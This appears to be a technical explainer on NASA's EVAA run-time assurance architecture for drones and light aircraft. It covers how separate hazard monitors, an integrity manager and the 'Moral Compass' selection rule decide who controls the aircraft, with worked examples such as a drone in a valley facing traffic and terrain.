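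NASA's air collision monitor was due to join EVAA in the third of four software builds, together with the new ground monitor. The team never completed the flights for midair collision avoidance, so the NASA article on the project's results reports simulator tests instead. EVAA later flew as "middleware" in a Sikorsky S-76 helicopter, where it let other collision-avoidance software take control. Keith Button's article in Aerospace America describes encounters over Long Island Sound in which a computer-controlled Black Hawk flew into the S-76's path. One of the packages under test was ACAS Xr, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory helped develop. These flights are evidence that EVAA can host an outside program, but they did not test NASA's air monitor.

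Well-clear separation was listed for the fourth build. In November 2025, the defense company Shield AI flew a related monitor combined with ground avoidance on a Bearhawk 5 airplane. Logan (2025) writes in *Resilient Shield*, the company's own account, that Skoog leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, its partner in the work. The software is a successor to EVAA's approach, so its flights do not add to EVAA's test record.

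It is unclear whether EVAA has included weather avoidance. Skoog said in 2021 that it did not. MTSI's *Supervised Autonomous Function Executive*, a briefing from a contractor whose staff worked within NASA's team, lists weather avoidance among the demonstrated capabilities of EVAA and a derivative called SAFE. The briefing gives no details of the demonstration and describes MTSI's own flight demonstration as still to come.

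### How the design changed between 2017 and 2020

Skoog's diagram, from about 2017, has eight monitors: terrain, obstacles, other aircraft, separation, airspace boundaries, weather, people, and privacy and personal space. Hook and Skoog's diagram, from about 2020, has five, omitting weather, people and privacy. The later diagram may just be simplified, but NASA's list of EVAA safety features from the same period also omits these three. The project seems to have concentrated on hazards that engineers can define as distances. Privacy would be hard to define this way because an acceptable distance depends on the people below and on what the aircraft's cameras record.

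The 2020 diagram reduces the six mission functions to a single box labeled "Complex Function". This suits the architecture's purpose, since the monitors need no information about how that box works. The diagram also labels the signals between the parts, which the 2017 drawing mostly leaves out.

Hook and Skoog describe four ways EVAA differs from the illustration in ASTM's 2017 standard, which shows one monitor, one recovery controller and one switch. EVAA has several monitors, replaces a simpler input manager with an integrity manager, divides the recovery controller between the coupler and the autopilot, and adds another switch for flight with degraded data.

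### Why the monitors do not negotiate

In EVAA, each monitor needs only one connection, to the Moral Compass, so eight monitors need eight connections and a ninth adds one more. If the monitors instead exchanged proposals until one maneuver satisfied all of them, eight monitors would form 28 pairs, each needing its own interface and tests. The exchange would also take time, and engineers would have to prove that it always finished before the last escape maneuver became impossible.

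Skoog told Aviation Week that EVAA must avoid a "force fight" between monitors. He compared EVAA to an airplane with two sets of controls, where firm rules establish which pilot is flying. Averaging the monitors' requests would be dangerous. If the traffic monitor requests a left turn and the ground monitor requests an equal right turn, the average is straight ahead, which neither monitor has identified as safe.

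Hook and Skoog also expect several simple systems to be more robust than one complex system. MTSI's derivative runs its components as separate processes that publish data for any other process to read. If the weather process crashes, the terrain process can keep working.

A monitor designed to avoid one hazard can steer the aircraft into another. Skoog and colleagues' patent describes a partial remedy. Before the air collision monitor chooses an escape, it sends its predicted paths to the ground system. The ground system calculates whether the aircraft would need to avoid terrain from the end of each path. If so, it marks the path as invalid, and the air monitor drops it. For example, if the options are a descending left turn, a level right turn and a climb, the ground check might remove only the descending turn.

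This exchange runs in a fixed order without negotiation, but it makes one monitor depend on another. For example, an error in the terrain map could rule out the air monitor's best escape. The first phase of EVAA was meant to test monitors without such links, but Skoog's 2017 diagram includes a signal labeled "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence", which suggests the team planned to share some information about blocked escapes.

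### What the monitors share

Monitors with separate tasks use common data, including terrain supplied by the map manager. In the patent, the map manager avoids searching the entire stored map by keeping a square of nine cells around the aircraft, each half a degree wide, or 30 nautical miles from north to south. As the aircraft leaves the middle cell, the software drops the cells behind it and loads new ones ahead. The software can hold the terrain at several levels of detail, with points roughly 100, 300 or 1,500 feet apart, and it uses the coarser data where the aircraft's predicted position is less certain.

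Navigation errors affect nearly every monitor. The terrain monitor allows for them by searching a circle around each point of the predicted path. In the patent's method, the radius of the circle is

*r* = √(*e*² + (*d* tan ε)²) + *b*

where *e* is the estimated position error, *d* the distance ahead, ε the possible error in the direction of the track and *b* the wingspan. For a drone with a 15-foot wingspan, a 50-foot position error and a 2-degree track error, the radius is 76 feet at a distance of 1,000 feet and 230 feet at 6,000 feet.

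The circle protects the drone only if the error estimate is right. If the navigation system places the drone 500 feet from its true position while estimating an error of 50 feet, the terrain monitor searches the wrong strip of ground. The airspace monitor measures the distance to the boundary from the same wrong position. Separating the two monitors doesn't prevent this, so EVAA relies on the integrity manager to catch the error.

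Shared inputs matter most where two monitors guard against the same accident. Suppose the well-clear monitor and the air collision monitor each miss one dangerous encounter in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same encounter once in a million. But if the traffic sensors they share fail to detect the other aircraft in one encounter in 10,000, both monitors miss those encounters, and the combined failure rate is at least 100 times higher than if their failures were independent.

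In 2021 Skoog told Aviation Week that the monitors now shared code too. The newest version used one collision-avoidance program for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace boundaries. NASA's older slides had already applied the Auto GCAS sequence of steps to all kinds of threats, and a hill can be treated as a threat that does not move. Skoog said that using one program kept the amount of code small and that a new capability took only a few extra lines.

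The common code weakens the claim that many simple systems are more robust than one, because a mistake in it can disable all four monitors at once. If the code mishandled longitude at the 180th meridian, for instance, an aircraft crossing that line could lose its protection against terrain and traffic together. Running the monitors as separate processes would not help, because each would run the same faulty calculation on the same position. Each monitor still considers only one hazard, so it needs few test cases, and engineers can study one program closely instead of four. Writing the monitors independently would reduce the risk of a shared failure, but it would multiply the verification work that EVAA was meant to limit.

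### How EVAA takes over and hands back control

When a monitor takes over, EVAA temporarily takes control away from the mission software instead of correcting its command. Some other run-time assurance designs change an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe, so the mission software still influences the flight during an intervention. In EVAA, if the mission software requests a gentle right turn during a recovery to the left, the request has no effect on the recovery.

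Displacement makes the recovery easier to predict, because the aircraft flies one of a few maneuvers that engineers have tested, but it is also more disruptive. Once the patent's terrain monitor begins an escape, it keeps to that escape, which prevents it from switching back and forth between left and right. It ends the maneuver and gives up control once a recovery straight ahead would clear the terrain.

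The mission program may resume from an unplanned position. A drone that flies at 45 knots for 20 seconds under a monitor's control covers about 1,500 feet, possibly away from its route. A simple waypoint follower would then turn back toward the next waypoint, and if the hill were still in the way, the terrain monitor would soon take over again. The in-flight re-planner can prevent these repeated takeovers by finding a route around the hill.

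The change of control is more noticeable when a human is flying. In the X-Plane demonstration, software lead Ethan Williams flew with a joystick from his home, and EVAA interrupted him when it detected a hazard. A pilot who doesn't know why the airplane has begun to turn may fight the maneuver or try to switch the system off.

### How EVAA tells people what it is doing

The Intent Manager signals to people what the aircraft is about to do. In Hook and Skoog's diagram, it sends information through voice, sound, lights and the ground control station. NASA installed a sound and lighting system on the test aircraft in May 2017, presumably for people near a drone who have no screen.

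EVAA's actions should be easier to explain than those of a planner that weighs everything together, because one monitor has control at a time, in response to one hazard. A message such as "turning left to avoid terrain" can therefore give the true cause of the maneuver.

The patent describes how such a display could work for terrain. The display appears with a tone when any escape would bring the aircraft within 15 seconds of hitting the ground. It shows the time remaining for escapes to the left, straight ahead and to the right, so the pilot can see the choices narrow before the takeover. The normal navigation screen returns when every escape has more than 30 seconds left, and the gap between the two limits keeps the display from flickering on and off. When no time remains for any escape, another screen directs the pilot through the selected maneuver.

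According to a poster on JPL's website, a research team with an advisor from California State University, Northridge, and collaborators at Armstrong planned similar displays for ground and air hazards, a separate display for evaluating approaching aircraft, and an operational display called EVAA Aware. One aim was to calibrate trust, so that operators rely on the system as much as its performance justifies. The team planned simulator studies with people at the controls, using the Bedford scale to measure workload and modified versions of the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how well an aircraft handles. The poster contains no results.

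The project also aimed to lay the basis for a mechanism that would adjust EVAA's actions and its division of tasks to suit the operator. If that mechanism could change who controls the aircraft, and not just report what the aircraft plans to do, engineers would have to verify it as strictly as the switch.

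## What happens when a sensor, the software or the aircraft fails?

EVAA handles its own health separately from hazards such as terrain and traffic. A component called the integrity manager checks whether the sensors and software are reliable. A collision monitor responds to a hazard with a maneuver, but a maneuver can't repair a broken position sensor. A bad sensor can also cause errors in several working monitors at once, as with the 500-foot position error in the previous section.

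NASA planned "a host of health monitors" for the fourth software build. Hook and Skoog's 2020 diagram labels such checks inside the integrity manager as self-health, dynamic consistency and outer-loop integrity. The slides do not give the checks' formulas or limits.

A self-health check catches only faults that a device can detect in itself, such as a satellite receiver losing too many satellites or a processor failing a memory test. To find faults that leave the device apparently healthy, a dynamic consistency check compares measurements related by the laws of motion. For example, an aircraft's measured position should change at the rate given by its measured velocity.

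Hook and Skoog contrast integrity with redundancy. Two identical receivers are redundant, but a flaw in their shared software can make both give the same wrong position, and comparing them would not reveal the error. A velocity measured by a different kind of instrument is more likely to expose it.

The integrity manager must also handle derived values, which software calculates from several measurements. *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance* (Skoog and Hook, 2019), a report for the FAA, describes a Cessna test airplane whose software estimates the angle at which air meets the wing. The estimate depends on the flap setting, and small airplanes generally have no signal for flap position. If the software assumed the wrong setting, the estimate could be wrong even though every sensor was working.

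### A frozen position and a drifting one

Armstrong tried a simple integrity check on a small drone. According to Skoog and Hook, the team deliberately fed the drone's autopilot unreliable position data, and the aircraft would go out of control when the data failed. A monitor measured how far the position changed from one frame of data to the next. If the change exceeded a preset limit, the monitor switched control to a human pilot.

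A limit on sudden jumps would miss a frozen position, which does not jump at all. Comparing the change in position with the velocity catches both faults. The mismatch over a time step Δ*t* is

*r* = | (*p*_new − *p*_old) − *v* Δ*t* |

where *p* is the measured position along the track and *v* the measured velocity. Take a drone flying at 45 knots, or 76 feet per second, with one check per second and an illustrative limit of 20 feet.

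| Condition | Measured change in position | Mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 76 ft | 0 ft | Passes |
| Position frozen in cruise | 0 ft | 76 ft | Trips at the first check |
| Position jumps 500 ft forward | 576 ft | 500 ft, then 0 ft | Trips once |
| Position drifts 5 ft per second | 81 ft | 5 ft | Passes |
| Position frozen in a hover | 0 ft | 0 ft | Passes |

The drift is the dangerous case because after 100 seconds the position is 500 feet wrong and the check has passed every time. The jump is also awkward because the mismatch disappears after one second while the error remains, so the software has to record that the check failed.

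Tightening the limit causes more false alarms. If each position reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 feet, a 5-foot limit would trip on about a quarter of healthy readings. The 20-foot limit would cause a false alarm about once in five days of continuous flight.

A second check over a longer period would catch some drifts that the first misses. Over 60 seconds, a velocity error of 1 foot per second adds up to 60 feet, so this check needs a looser limit, perhaps 100 feet. It would catch the drift of 5 feet per second after about 20 seconds. A drift of 1 foot per second would still pass, and would put the position 500 feet off in a little over eight minutes.

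Neither check works if the velocity comes from the same faulty source as the position, because the two then agree. A mismatch also doesn't show which sensor is broken, since a stuck velocity reading looks much like a frozen position. A third source can show which one is wrong. The plan for the HQ-90 included visual odometry, which estimates motion from successive camera images.

Armstrong's experiment also showed that handovers can be confusing. The monitor tripped several times in every flight, and at times it was unclear whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying. The team tried delaying the alert to the pilot but concluded that the alert should be prompt and aggressive.

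### Checks that take minutes

An autopilot's inner loop keeps the aircraft steady, and its outer loop steers it along a route. The FAA report used the name "outer loop integrity verifier" for the whole scheme in which a human pilot backs up a cheap autopilot, but in EVAA the name refers to just one part of the integrity manager. Skoog's diagram lists three checks in that part: boundary crosschecks, monitor persistence checks and mission progress checks.

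A boundary crosscheck presumably compares a monitor's output with the aircraft's actual situation. If the aircraft has crossed a geofence and the airspace monitor has issued no request, then the monitor, the map or the position estimate must be wrong.

The persistence check is based on how long a monitor keeps control. Ground recoveries usually last seconds, so a terrain monitor that has held control for ten minutes over flat country has probably failed. The limit is harder to choose in mountains, where one minute would catch a stuck monitor quickly but could cut short a genuine escape from a long canyon.

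Mission progress checks can reveal failures even when every component seems to work correctly, as when a drone keeps turning back toward the same hill and triggers a takeover each time. They don't identify the cause, however, and progress can be slow when nothing is broken. For example, a drone with an airspeed of 45 knots advances at only 5 knots into a 40-knot headwind.

### Why the 2020 design has a second switch

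Hook and Skoog give three brief reasons for the second switch. It addresses what to do when integrity degrades, lets the safety monitors keep working in an emergency, and allows for "certitude differences" with emergency systems. They do not elaborate, but each reason corresponds to a real weakness of a single switch.

If the sensor data are bad, the monitor with the most corrupted input may report the highest consequence, so something else has to check whether the data are fit to use. The diagram shows two switch controllers, one with the Moral Compass and another that appears to belong to the integrity manager.

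An emergency also lasts longer than a collision recovery. If a drone's engine stops at 1,500 feet and the drone glides at 60 knots, moving ten feet forward for every foot it descends, it will reach the ground in about two and a half minutes. If the forced-landing function controlled the only switch during that time, the traffic monitor could not act when another aircraft crossed the glide path. A second switch could instead let the forced-landing function replace the mission software, so the monitors could still interrupt it. That arrangement fits the slides' second line, though the diagram does not make the wiring clear.

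The monitors would still need new predictions, because a drone without an engine cannot climb to avoid traffic or in response to a terrain monitor near the landing site.

The third line probably concerns how much certainty each function needs. Auto GCAS does nothing when its data are doubtful, but after an engine failure the aircraft will come down anyway, and doing nothing leaves the landing site to chance. A map-based estimate of an 80 percent chance that a field is still empty may not justify interrupting a healthy flight, but after an engine failure it is a good reason to glide toward that field instead of a housing estate.

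### Choosing where to come down

Forced landing is the contingency function with the most public evidence. Skoog's 2016 plan based it on data loaded before takeoff. His later diagram includes a function named "Where-to-Land" and lists risk among the layers held by the map manager. NASA's *Research, Technology, and Engineering Report* (2021) confirms that the team added emergency forced landing to EVAA, and NASA says its results matched or exceeded what human pilots achieve by sight in rural and wilderness areas. These sources do not explain how EVAA finds or ranks landing sites, but research on other forced-landing systems shows how it can be done.

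The first step is to find the landing sites within reach. *Landing Site Reachability in a Forced Landing* describes an early method that uses the aircraft's glide angle to draw a footprint around it and treats every runway inside as reachable. For the drone above, the footprint in still air has a radius of 15,000 feet. A 20-knot wind shifts the footprint by about 5,000 feet, so the drone can glide about 10,000 feet upwind or 20,000 feet downwind.

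The footprint leaves out the final maneuver to line up with the site. Reversing course at 30 degrees of bank would cost this drone about 200 feet of height. That hardly matters at 10,000 feet, but at 500 feet it takes two-fifths of the remaining height. A proposal for single-engine airplanes, co-written by Atkins, avoids the problem by calculating each glide as a series of arcs and straight segments. It looks for landing sites in a public road database, excludes curves and obstacles such as overpasses, and sorts the remaining stretches by a safety score.

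Ranking landing sites requires an estimate of the harm at each one. Arcot, Scherer and Strabala's 2020 patent, *Contingency landing site map generation system*, describes separate risk maps for people on the ground, property and the aircraft. Separate maps suit EVAA's priorities because NASA puts human safety first, then property, then the mission, and accepts that an unpiloted aircraft may be destroyed to protect a piloted one. Di Donato and Atkins note in *Evaluating Risk to People and Property for Aircraft Emergency Landing Planning* that pilots now choose the site themselves, quickly and under a heavy workload.

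A simple measure of the risk to people is the expected number in the aircraft's path:

*E* = population density × area swept by the aircraft

If the drone sweeps 3,000 square feet as it lands, *E* is about 0.32 in a suburb with 3,000 people per square mile and about 0.001 on farmland with 10. This estimate leaves out the protection that buildings give, but it shows why a planner would favor the farmland.

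The chance of falling short can reverse the choice. If the farm lies beyond the suburb and the drone has a 5 percent chance of coming down among the houses on the way, the expected number for the farm rises to about 0.017. A patch of scrub within easy reach, with 100 people per square mile, has an expected number of about 0.011, so it is the better choice even though its population density is ten times the farm's. A planner that listed the reachable sites and then ranked them by population density alone would pick the farm.

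Population maps generally count residents, so a stored map could show a field as empty on the day of a fair. The glide path carries risks too. In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) describe a planner that limits disruption to departing and arriving air traffic while accounting for risk on the ground.

### Return, re-entry and loss of control

EVAA's other contingency functions are known mostly by their labels. "RTB" in Skoog's diagram stands for return to base, which would suit a fault that leaves the aircraft able to fly, such as a lost radio link. The diagram does not show what triggers it. Another of his slides mentions "Safe-Ditch" contingency management for the HQ-90 without describing it.

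"Geo-Recover" appears to bring the aircraft back after it has left its permitted airspace. The ordinary geofence monitor acts to prevent a crossing, so it cannot help once a gust or a navigation error has carried the aircraft outside. A badly designed monitor could even keep the aircraft out by turning it away from the fence.

In the diagram, prevention of and recovery from loss of control appear beside the flight control system, each with an unexplained asterisk, so it is unclear whether EVAA was to perform them or leave them to the autopilot. Skoog and Hook attribute more than 40 percent of fatal accidents in small aircraft to loss of control.

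Their report gives a simplified example of prevention, in which an autopilot must not roll an airplane past 90 degrees of bank. With the damping they assume, an airplane rolling at *p* degrees per second will roll a further *p*/2 degrees if nobody corrects it. At 60 degrees per second, the monitor must therefore disconnect the autopilot by 60 degrees of bank. The monitor can wait longer if the backup responds faster. Their equations allow it to wait until about 69 degrees if a pilot applies full opposite control after half a second, and until about 79 if the correction is immediate.

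For a real Cessna, the report proposes much tighter limits, including 30 degrees of bank and a minimum of 80 knots with the flaps up. The monitor would also disconnect the autopilot if the airplane was within five seconds of breaking a speed limit. That matters because the Cessna's existing autopilot, although certified, ignores airspeed and so can stall the airplane by holding a climb that the engine cannot sustain.

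### Which failures the design can tolerate

EVAA's designers expect the mission software to fail sometimes and rely on the monitors to keep those failures from causing an accident. If the monitors, the switch, the integrity manager or the recovery maneuvers fail, there may be no backup. The revised ASTM standard (2021) therefore requires run-time assurance components to meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets.

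Some illustrative rates show why the reliability of the trusted part can matter more than that of the mission software. If the mission software does something dangerous once in 100 flight hours, and the trusted part fails to stop it once in 10,000 times, the result is one accident per million hours. If the trusted part also causes an accident once in 100,000 hours by commanding a harmful recovery, that adds ten accidents per million hours. Making the mission software ten times better would reduce the total only from 11 to 10.1, while making the trusted part ten times better in both respects would reduce it to 1.1. Multiplying the first two rates assumes that the failures are independent, and a sensor shared by the mission software and several monitors would undermine that assumption.

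A trusted part can also fail silently. A terrain program that has crashed requests no maneuver, and neither does a working one that has found no hill, so the Moral Compass cannot distinguish the two by their requests alone. The integrity manager has to detect that the program has stopped. It must also avoid shutting down a healthy monitor by mistake, which would remove the aircraft's protection too.

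## Who gets control when two monitors disagree?

When two monitors disagree, EVAA gives control to the one that reports the higher consequence. The Moral Compass only compares these values and does no moral reasoning, despite its name. People decide which harms matter more when they write the Rules of Behavior. NASA ranks human safety first, then property, then the mission.

### The selection rule

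The pseudocode below condenses Skoog's account to Aviation Week and the signals in Hook and Skoog's diagram.

```
repeat every control cycle:
    selected = mission guidance, with its consequence
    for each monitor that predicts a boundary violation:
        consequence = Rules_of_Behavior(violation data)
        if consequence > selected consequence:
            selected = this monitor's maneuver, with its consequence
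    send selected to the command coupler
```

A consequence measures the harm of ignoring a monitor. It does not include any harm that the monitor's own maneuver might cause.

Mission guidance also has a consequence value in the comparison, which would normally be low. But if a drone is carrying blood to an injured hiker, the people who write the rules might rank the delivery above a minor airspace violation, and the drone would then fly through the geofence. A trusted component has to assign or cap the value, because a faulty, unverified mission program could otherwise report one high enough to keep every monitor from taking control.

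The pseudocode needs no instruction for handing control back, because once the aircraft has cleared a hill, the terrain monitor stops predicting a violation and mission guidance again has the highest consequence. Hobbs and colleagues call this release "unlatched" because it happens as soon as the warning condition ends. An aircraft flying along the edge of a boundary could then switch repeatedly between recovery and mission guidance. A "latched" design continues the recovery until the aircraft meets a separate release condition, which for Auto GCAS is a collision-free course.

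The simplest place for a latch in EVAA would be inside each monitor. The terrain monitor would keep submitting its consequence until its escape was complete. The Moral Compass would still compare all the requests, so a more serious traffic warning could interrupt the escape.

### A drone in a valley

Suppose a drone is flying north up a valley at 45 knots. A light airplane with a pilot aboard is flying straight toward it at 110 knots, at the same height and 2,000 feet away, so they will collide in less than eight seconds. The ground 300 feet to the drone's right rises more steeply than the drone can climb. A geofence around a nature reserve is close on its left.

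The weights in this example are invented. The Rules of Behavior assign 100 to an accident that could kill someone, 10 to losing the drone, 3 to entering the reserve and 1 to delaying the mission.

The traffic monitor predicts the collision, receives a consequence of 100 and requests a right turn, the usual direction for aircraft that meet head-on. No other monitor has made a request yet, so the traffic monitor takes control. At 45 degrees of bank, the turn has a radius of about 180 feet. After about three seconds, the drone is so close to the slope that it is about to lose its last way to avoid the terrain, and the terrain monitor requests a turn back to the left.

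The terrain monitor's consequence is only 10, while the traffic monitor still reports 100 because it requires 500 feet of separation and the drone has moved only about 150 feet aside. So the right turn continues, and the drone hits the slope a little over five seconds after the turn began.

NASA accepts that EVAA may sacrifice an unpiloted aircraft in this way. The drone crashes because EVAA puts a threat to the pilot's life ahead of the terrain monitor's request until it is too late to avoid the ground, not because the selection rule includes a command to crash.

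If the slope were 900 feet away, the same rule would save both aircraft. The drone would have its 500 feet of separation after about eight seconds, and the traffic monitor would release control with 400 feet left for turning away from the slope. Hobbs and colleagues compare EVAA's method to how a human pilot responds to the most critical violation first and then to the next. The method works only if the first response leaves enough time and space for the second.

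### The same valley with people aboard

Now suppose the same flight carries two passengers. Hitting the slope could kill them, so the terrain monitor's consequence rises from 10 to 100. That equals the traffic monitor's, so the rule "select the highest" no longer determines which monitor gets control.

In the pseudocode above, a later monitor takes control only if its value is strictly higher, so a tie would go to whichever monitor the programmer listed first. NASA's published descriptions of EVAA do not include a rule for breaking ties.

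The Rules of Behavior could break this tie by counting the people each hazard endangers. A midair collision would endanger both passengers and the other pilot, while hitting the slope would endanger only the passengers. At 100 per person, the traffic monitor reports 300 and the terrain monitor 200. The traffic monitor therefore keeps control and the aircraft hits the slope with its passengers aboard, although a left turn at the start could have saved all three people.

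### Choosing a monitor or choosing a maneuver

The left turn was never an option under the selection rule because no monitor requested it. A different design would compare the maneuvers themselves and fly the one with the least severe worst-case outcome. The table shows the information this design would need when the traffic monitor first responds, assuming the other pilot has not seen the drone and holds course.

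| Maneuver | Harm from airplane | Harm from slope | Harm from geofence | Worst, nobody aboard | Worst, people aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Climb ahead | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Turn right | 0 | 10, or 100 with people aboard | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Turn left | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The climb fails because a drone climbing at 500 feet per minute gains only about 64 feet before the airplane arrives. If control goes to the monitor with the highest consequence, the drone turns right and is lost. Choosing among the maneuvers instead leads to the left turn, which only intrudes into the reserve. With people aboard, the left turn is still the best maneuver, and the tie between the monitors no longer matters.

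To write the two designs precisely, let *c*_i be the consequence that monitor *i* reports, and let *h*_i(*m*) be the harm from hazard *i* if the aircraft flies maneuver *m*:

choosing a monitor: find the *i* with the largest *c*_i and fly its requested maneuver

choosing a maneuver: fly the *m* that makes max_i *h*_i(*m*) as small as possible

The designs agree in the simplest conflicts, where each monitor requests one maneuver and that maneuver leads into every other monitor's hazard. The aircraft then suffers every harm except the one tied to the monitor it follows, so following the monitor with the largest *c* keeps the worst of those harms as small as possible.

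In Skoog's analogy for the Moral Compass, a cat runs in front of a car on a road beside a cliff, and the driver has to weigh hitting the cat against going over the edge. One "monitor" requests a swerve and the other requests staying on the road. Going off the cliff is the worse consequence, so the second monitor gets control, and the car hits the cat. Skoog says that the driver would pick the option with "the least consequence", but also that the Moral Compass picks the highest consequence. Both statements are correct because giving control to the monitor that guards against the worse consequence produces the less harmful outcome.

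A real driver might also brake. Like the left turn in the valley, braking could satisfy both monitors, and the designs can respond differently when such a maneuver exists. Hobbs and colleagues define two properties that help explain the difference. A recovery is "innocuous" if it has no unacceptable effect on the rest of the system, such as breaking a secondary safety rule, and "viable" if it leaves a safe action available later. The right turn in the valley is neither innocuous nor viable.

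Choosing a maneuver requires more predictions. Auto ACAS, the F-16 system for avoiding other aircraft, considers nine maneuvers. With eight monitors, a full table for nine maneuvers has 72 entries, and the software must update them as the aircraft moves. Each entry still concerns a single hazard, so the monitors could remain separate programs. But each monitor would have to evaluate maneuvers it would never request, and one wrong entry could change which maneuver the software chooses. If the other pilot in the valley also follows convention and turns right, the airplane moves toward the drone's left, and the harm from a left turn could rise from 0 to 100.

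Hobbs and colleagues describe this trade-off for run-time assurance in general. Integrated designs such as Auto ICAS can filter out maneuvers that avoid one hazard by creating another, but they cost much more and take much longer to develop. With separate monitors, the component that chooses among them becomes harder to verify.

### Which design NASA's documents describe

Most of the evidence suggests that the Moral Compass chooses one monitor. Skoog said in 2021 that it "purely selects what is the highest consequence", and that the monitor with that consequence controls the vehicle. NASA's article similarly says that control goes to the highest-consequence task.

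Hook and Skoog's diagram from about 2020 supports this account. It labels the Moral Compass "Select Highest Consequence" and shows the collision monitors sending it a maneuver type and a consequence. Those signals do not appear to contain enough information for the valley table, which requires a value for every maneuver under every hazard.

Skoog's older slides, from 2017 or 2018, include a diagram of EVAA's second phase with the same "Select Highest Consequence" label, but the diagram also has an undefined signal called "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence". The name suggests that monitors would share the maneuvers they had ruled out and the harm each would cause.

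The two labels could describe parts of the same process. In the valley, the terrain monitor would mark the right turn as non-viable with a consequence of 10, and the geofence monitor would mark the left turn with a consequence of 3. The traffic monitor would then request the left turn, and the Moral Compass would give the traffic monitor control because its consequence was still the highest. This combination gives the same result as the full table whenever at least one maneuver avoids the most serious hazard. It would also extend the patent's terrain check on escape paths to other hazards.

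NASA may have planned this sharing without completing it. The 2020 diagram does not include the signal. Hobbs and colleagues, who cite an earlier paper on EVAA, also criticize separate monitors because avoiding one boundary can lead an aircraft to cross another. In their example, an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence might avoid the ground first and violate the geofence as a result. They write that an integrated system could choose a recovery that stayed inside the fence. Their criticism would apply less to a version of EVAA that already filtered its maneuvers.

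*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* reports that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards and handled highly complex situations in ways that could exceed human abilities. Its summary does not explain how EVAA resolved the conflicts, and neither does the 2017 flight in which several monitors took turns in control. The documents establish that the Moral Compass chooses among monitors, but not whether any version of EVAA first removed the maneuvers that would create a worse problem.

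### Severity and odds

A later NASA article says instead that the Moral Compass switches control to the highest-priority task "based on weighing the odds of safety". Skoog's slides also use the phrase "Risk-Based Decision Making", and engineers usually define risk as a combination of probability and severity. Choosing based on the most severe outcome, as Skoog described in 2021, does not necessarily involve probability.

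The difference can change which monitor gets control. Let *p* be the probability of an accident if the aircraft ignores a monitor and *s* the severity of that accident. A system that weighed the odds could compare the expected harm:

expected harm = *p* × *s*

Suppose the traffic monitor estimates a 5 percent chance of a collision, because the other airplane will probably pass to one side, and the terrain monitor estimates a 90 percent chance of hitting a slope. The valley example gave a collision a severity weight of 100 and hitting a slope a weight of 10, so comparing severity alone would favor the traffic monitor. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives an expected harm of 5 for the collision and 9 for the slope, which would favor the terrain monitor.

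When the Moral Compass takes probability into account, the size of the weights also matters. If the rules assign 1,000 to a death instead of 100, the traffic monitor's expected harm rises to 50 and the monitor regains control. When the Moral Compass compares only severities, only the order of the weights matters, so 100, 10 and 3 lead to the same choices as 1,000, 20 and 2. People who agree that a life matters more than a drone can therefore share a severity ranking, but to use expected harm they must also agree on how much risk to a person would justify losing the drone.

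The reading that EVAA compares consequences by severity is better supported, though it could also account for probability. Skoog told Aviation Week that each monitor uses the rules to "calculate its consequence", which is more specific than the phrase about odds in a general article about the project. Hook and Skoog's diagram gives the monitors input data with its "associated uncertainty", so the calculation could include probability, but NASA has not published a formula that does so.

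The two methods would often agree for terrain, because by the time the terrain monitor requests control, ignoring the request would very likely lead to an accident. Traffic is less predictable because the other pilot may turn, so a probability estimate would make more difference there.

A system that ranks requests by severity alone still has to judge likelihood when it decides which requests to consider. If the traffic monitor submitted a request for every airplane with a one-in-a-million chance of collision, its consequence of 100 would outrank an almost certain crash into terrain. Skoog's 2016 slides give every safety system a step labeled "Determine Need to Evade & Threat Lethality". The need to evade determines whether a monitor should request control, and lethality helps determine how much harm would follow if the aircraft ignored the request.

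### Who writes the rules

Skoog expects a regulator, or whoever has authority over the area where the aircraft operates, to define the Rules of Behavior. Developers would then load them into the architecture without rewriting the monitors or the Moral Compass.

The rules could change during a flight. Warwick gave the example of a delivery drone that crosses open country in Oklahoma and then enters the airspace over Tulsa, where it adopts the local authority's rules on privacy and noise. He also recalled that some people had worried about NASA's test flights disturbing wildlife, and that Skoog had wanted the rules to account for this. Warwick thought that residents would trust drones more if they understood the rules and could see the drones following them.

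The choice in the valley could reverse if the geofence protected the approach to a busy runway instead of a nature reserve. Suppose the local rules there raise the consequence of crossing it from 3 to 100. The worst consequence of turning left is then 100, while that of turning right with nobody aboard is still 10, so both designs would fly the drone into the slope.

Local rules also create practical problems. A drone without a radio link would have to carry the rules for every area along its route. It would also need to know which area it was in, so a position error could make it apply the wrong authority's priorities. A new table of values can change which monitor gets control, so someone has to check the table as carefully as the code that uses it.

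The F-16 system is a limited precedent for adjustable protection. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its pilots can choose between a normal mode and one for very low flying, which has smaller safety buffers and so lets the jet get closer to the ground before the system acts. The people who write EVAA's rules can also change which hazard takes priority.

Civil regulators might not keep that power, because Warwick says EVAA's potential uses include military aircraft. A military operator could reasonably put an urgent mission ahead of saving an unpiloted aircraft. A delivery company might want to accept more risk to other people's property to protect an expensive drone.

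The delivery company's incentive is an example of moral hazard, which *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* (Morris, Maddalon and Miner) describes as a willingness to take undue risks because another party will bear the costs. An operator who sets the weights pays for a lost drone but may not pay the full cost of damage on the ground. This is a strong reason for a public authority to set at least the minimum weights for harm to outsiders. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) also calls for clear rules on who bears the risk and who is responsible when automated decisions cause harm.

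### Teaching a child and programming an aircraft

Skoog uses a second analogy, about parents and children, to explain how an aircraft could earn permission to fly on its own. A parent holds a toddler's hand while crossing the street because the toddler doesn't know what could hurt it. The radio link between a drone and its pilot serves the same purpose today. Years later the parent hands over the car keys and says to be back by ten, because the child has learned the rules and shown it can follow them.

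Skoog's team would use flight tests and simulations to put EVAA through many hazardous situations and collect data on whether it followed its rules. With enough data, Skoog says, the developers could argue that it can be trusted as much as a human to follow those rules. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to fly such a vehicle near the public.

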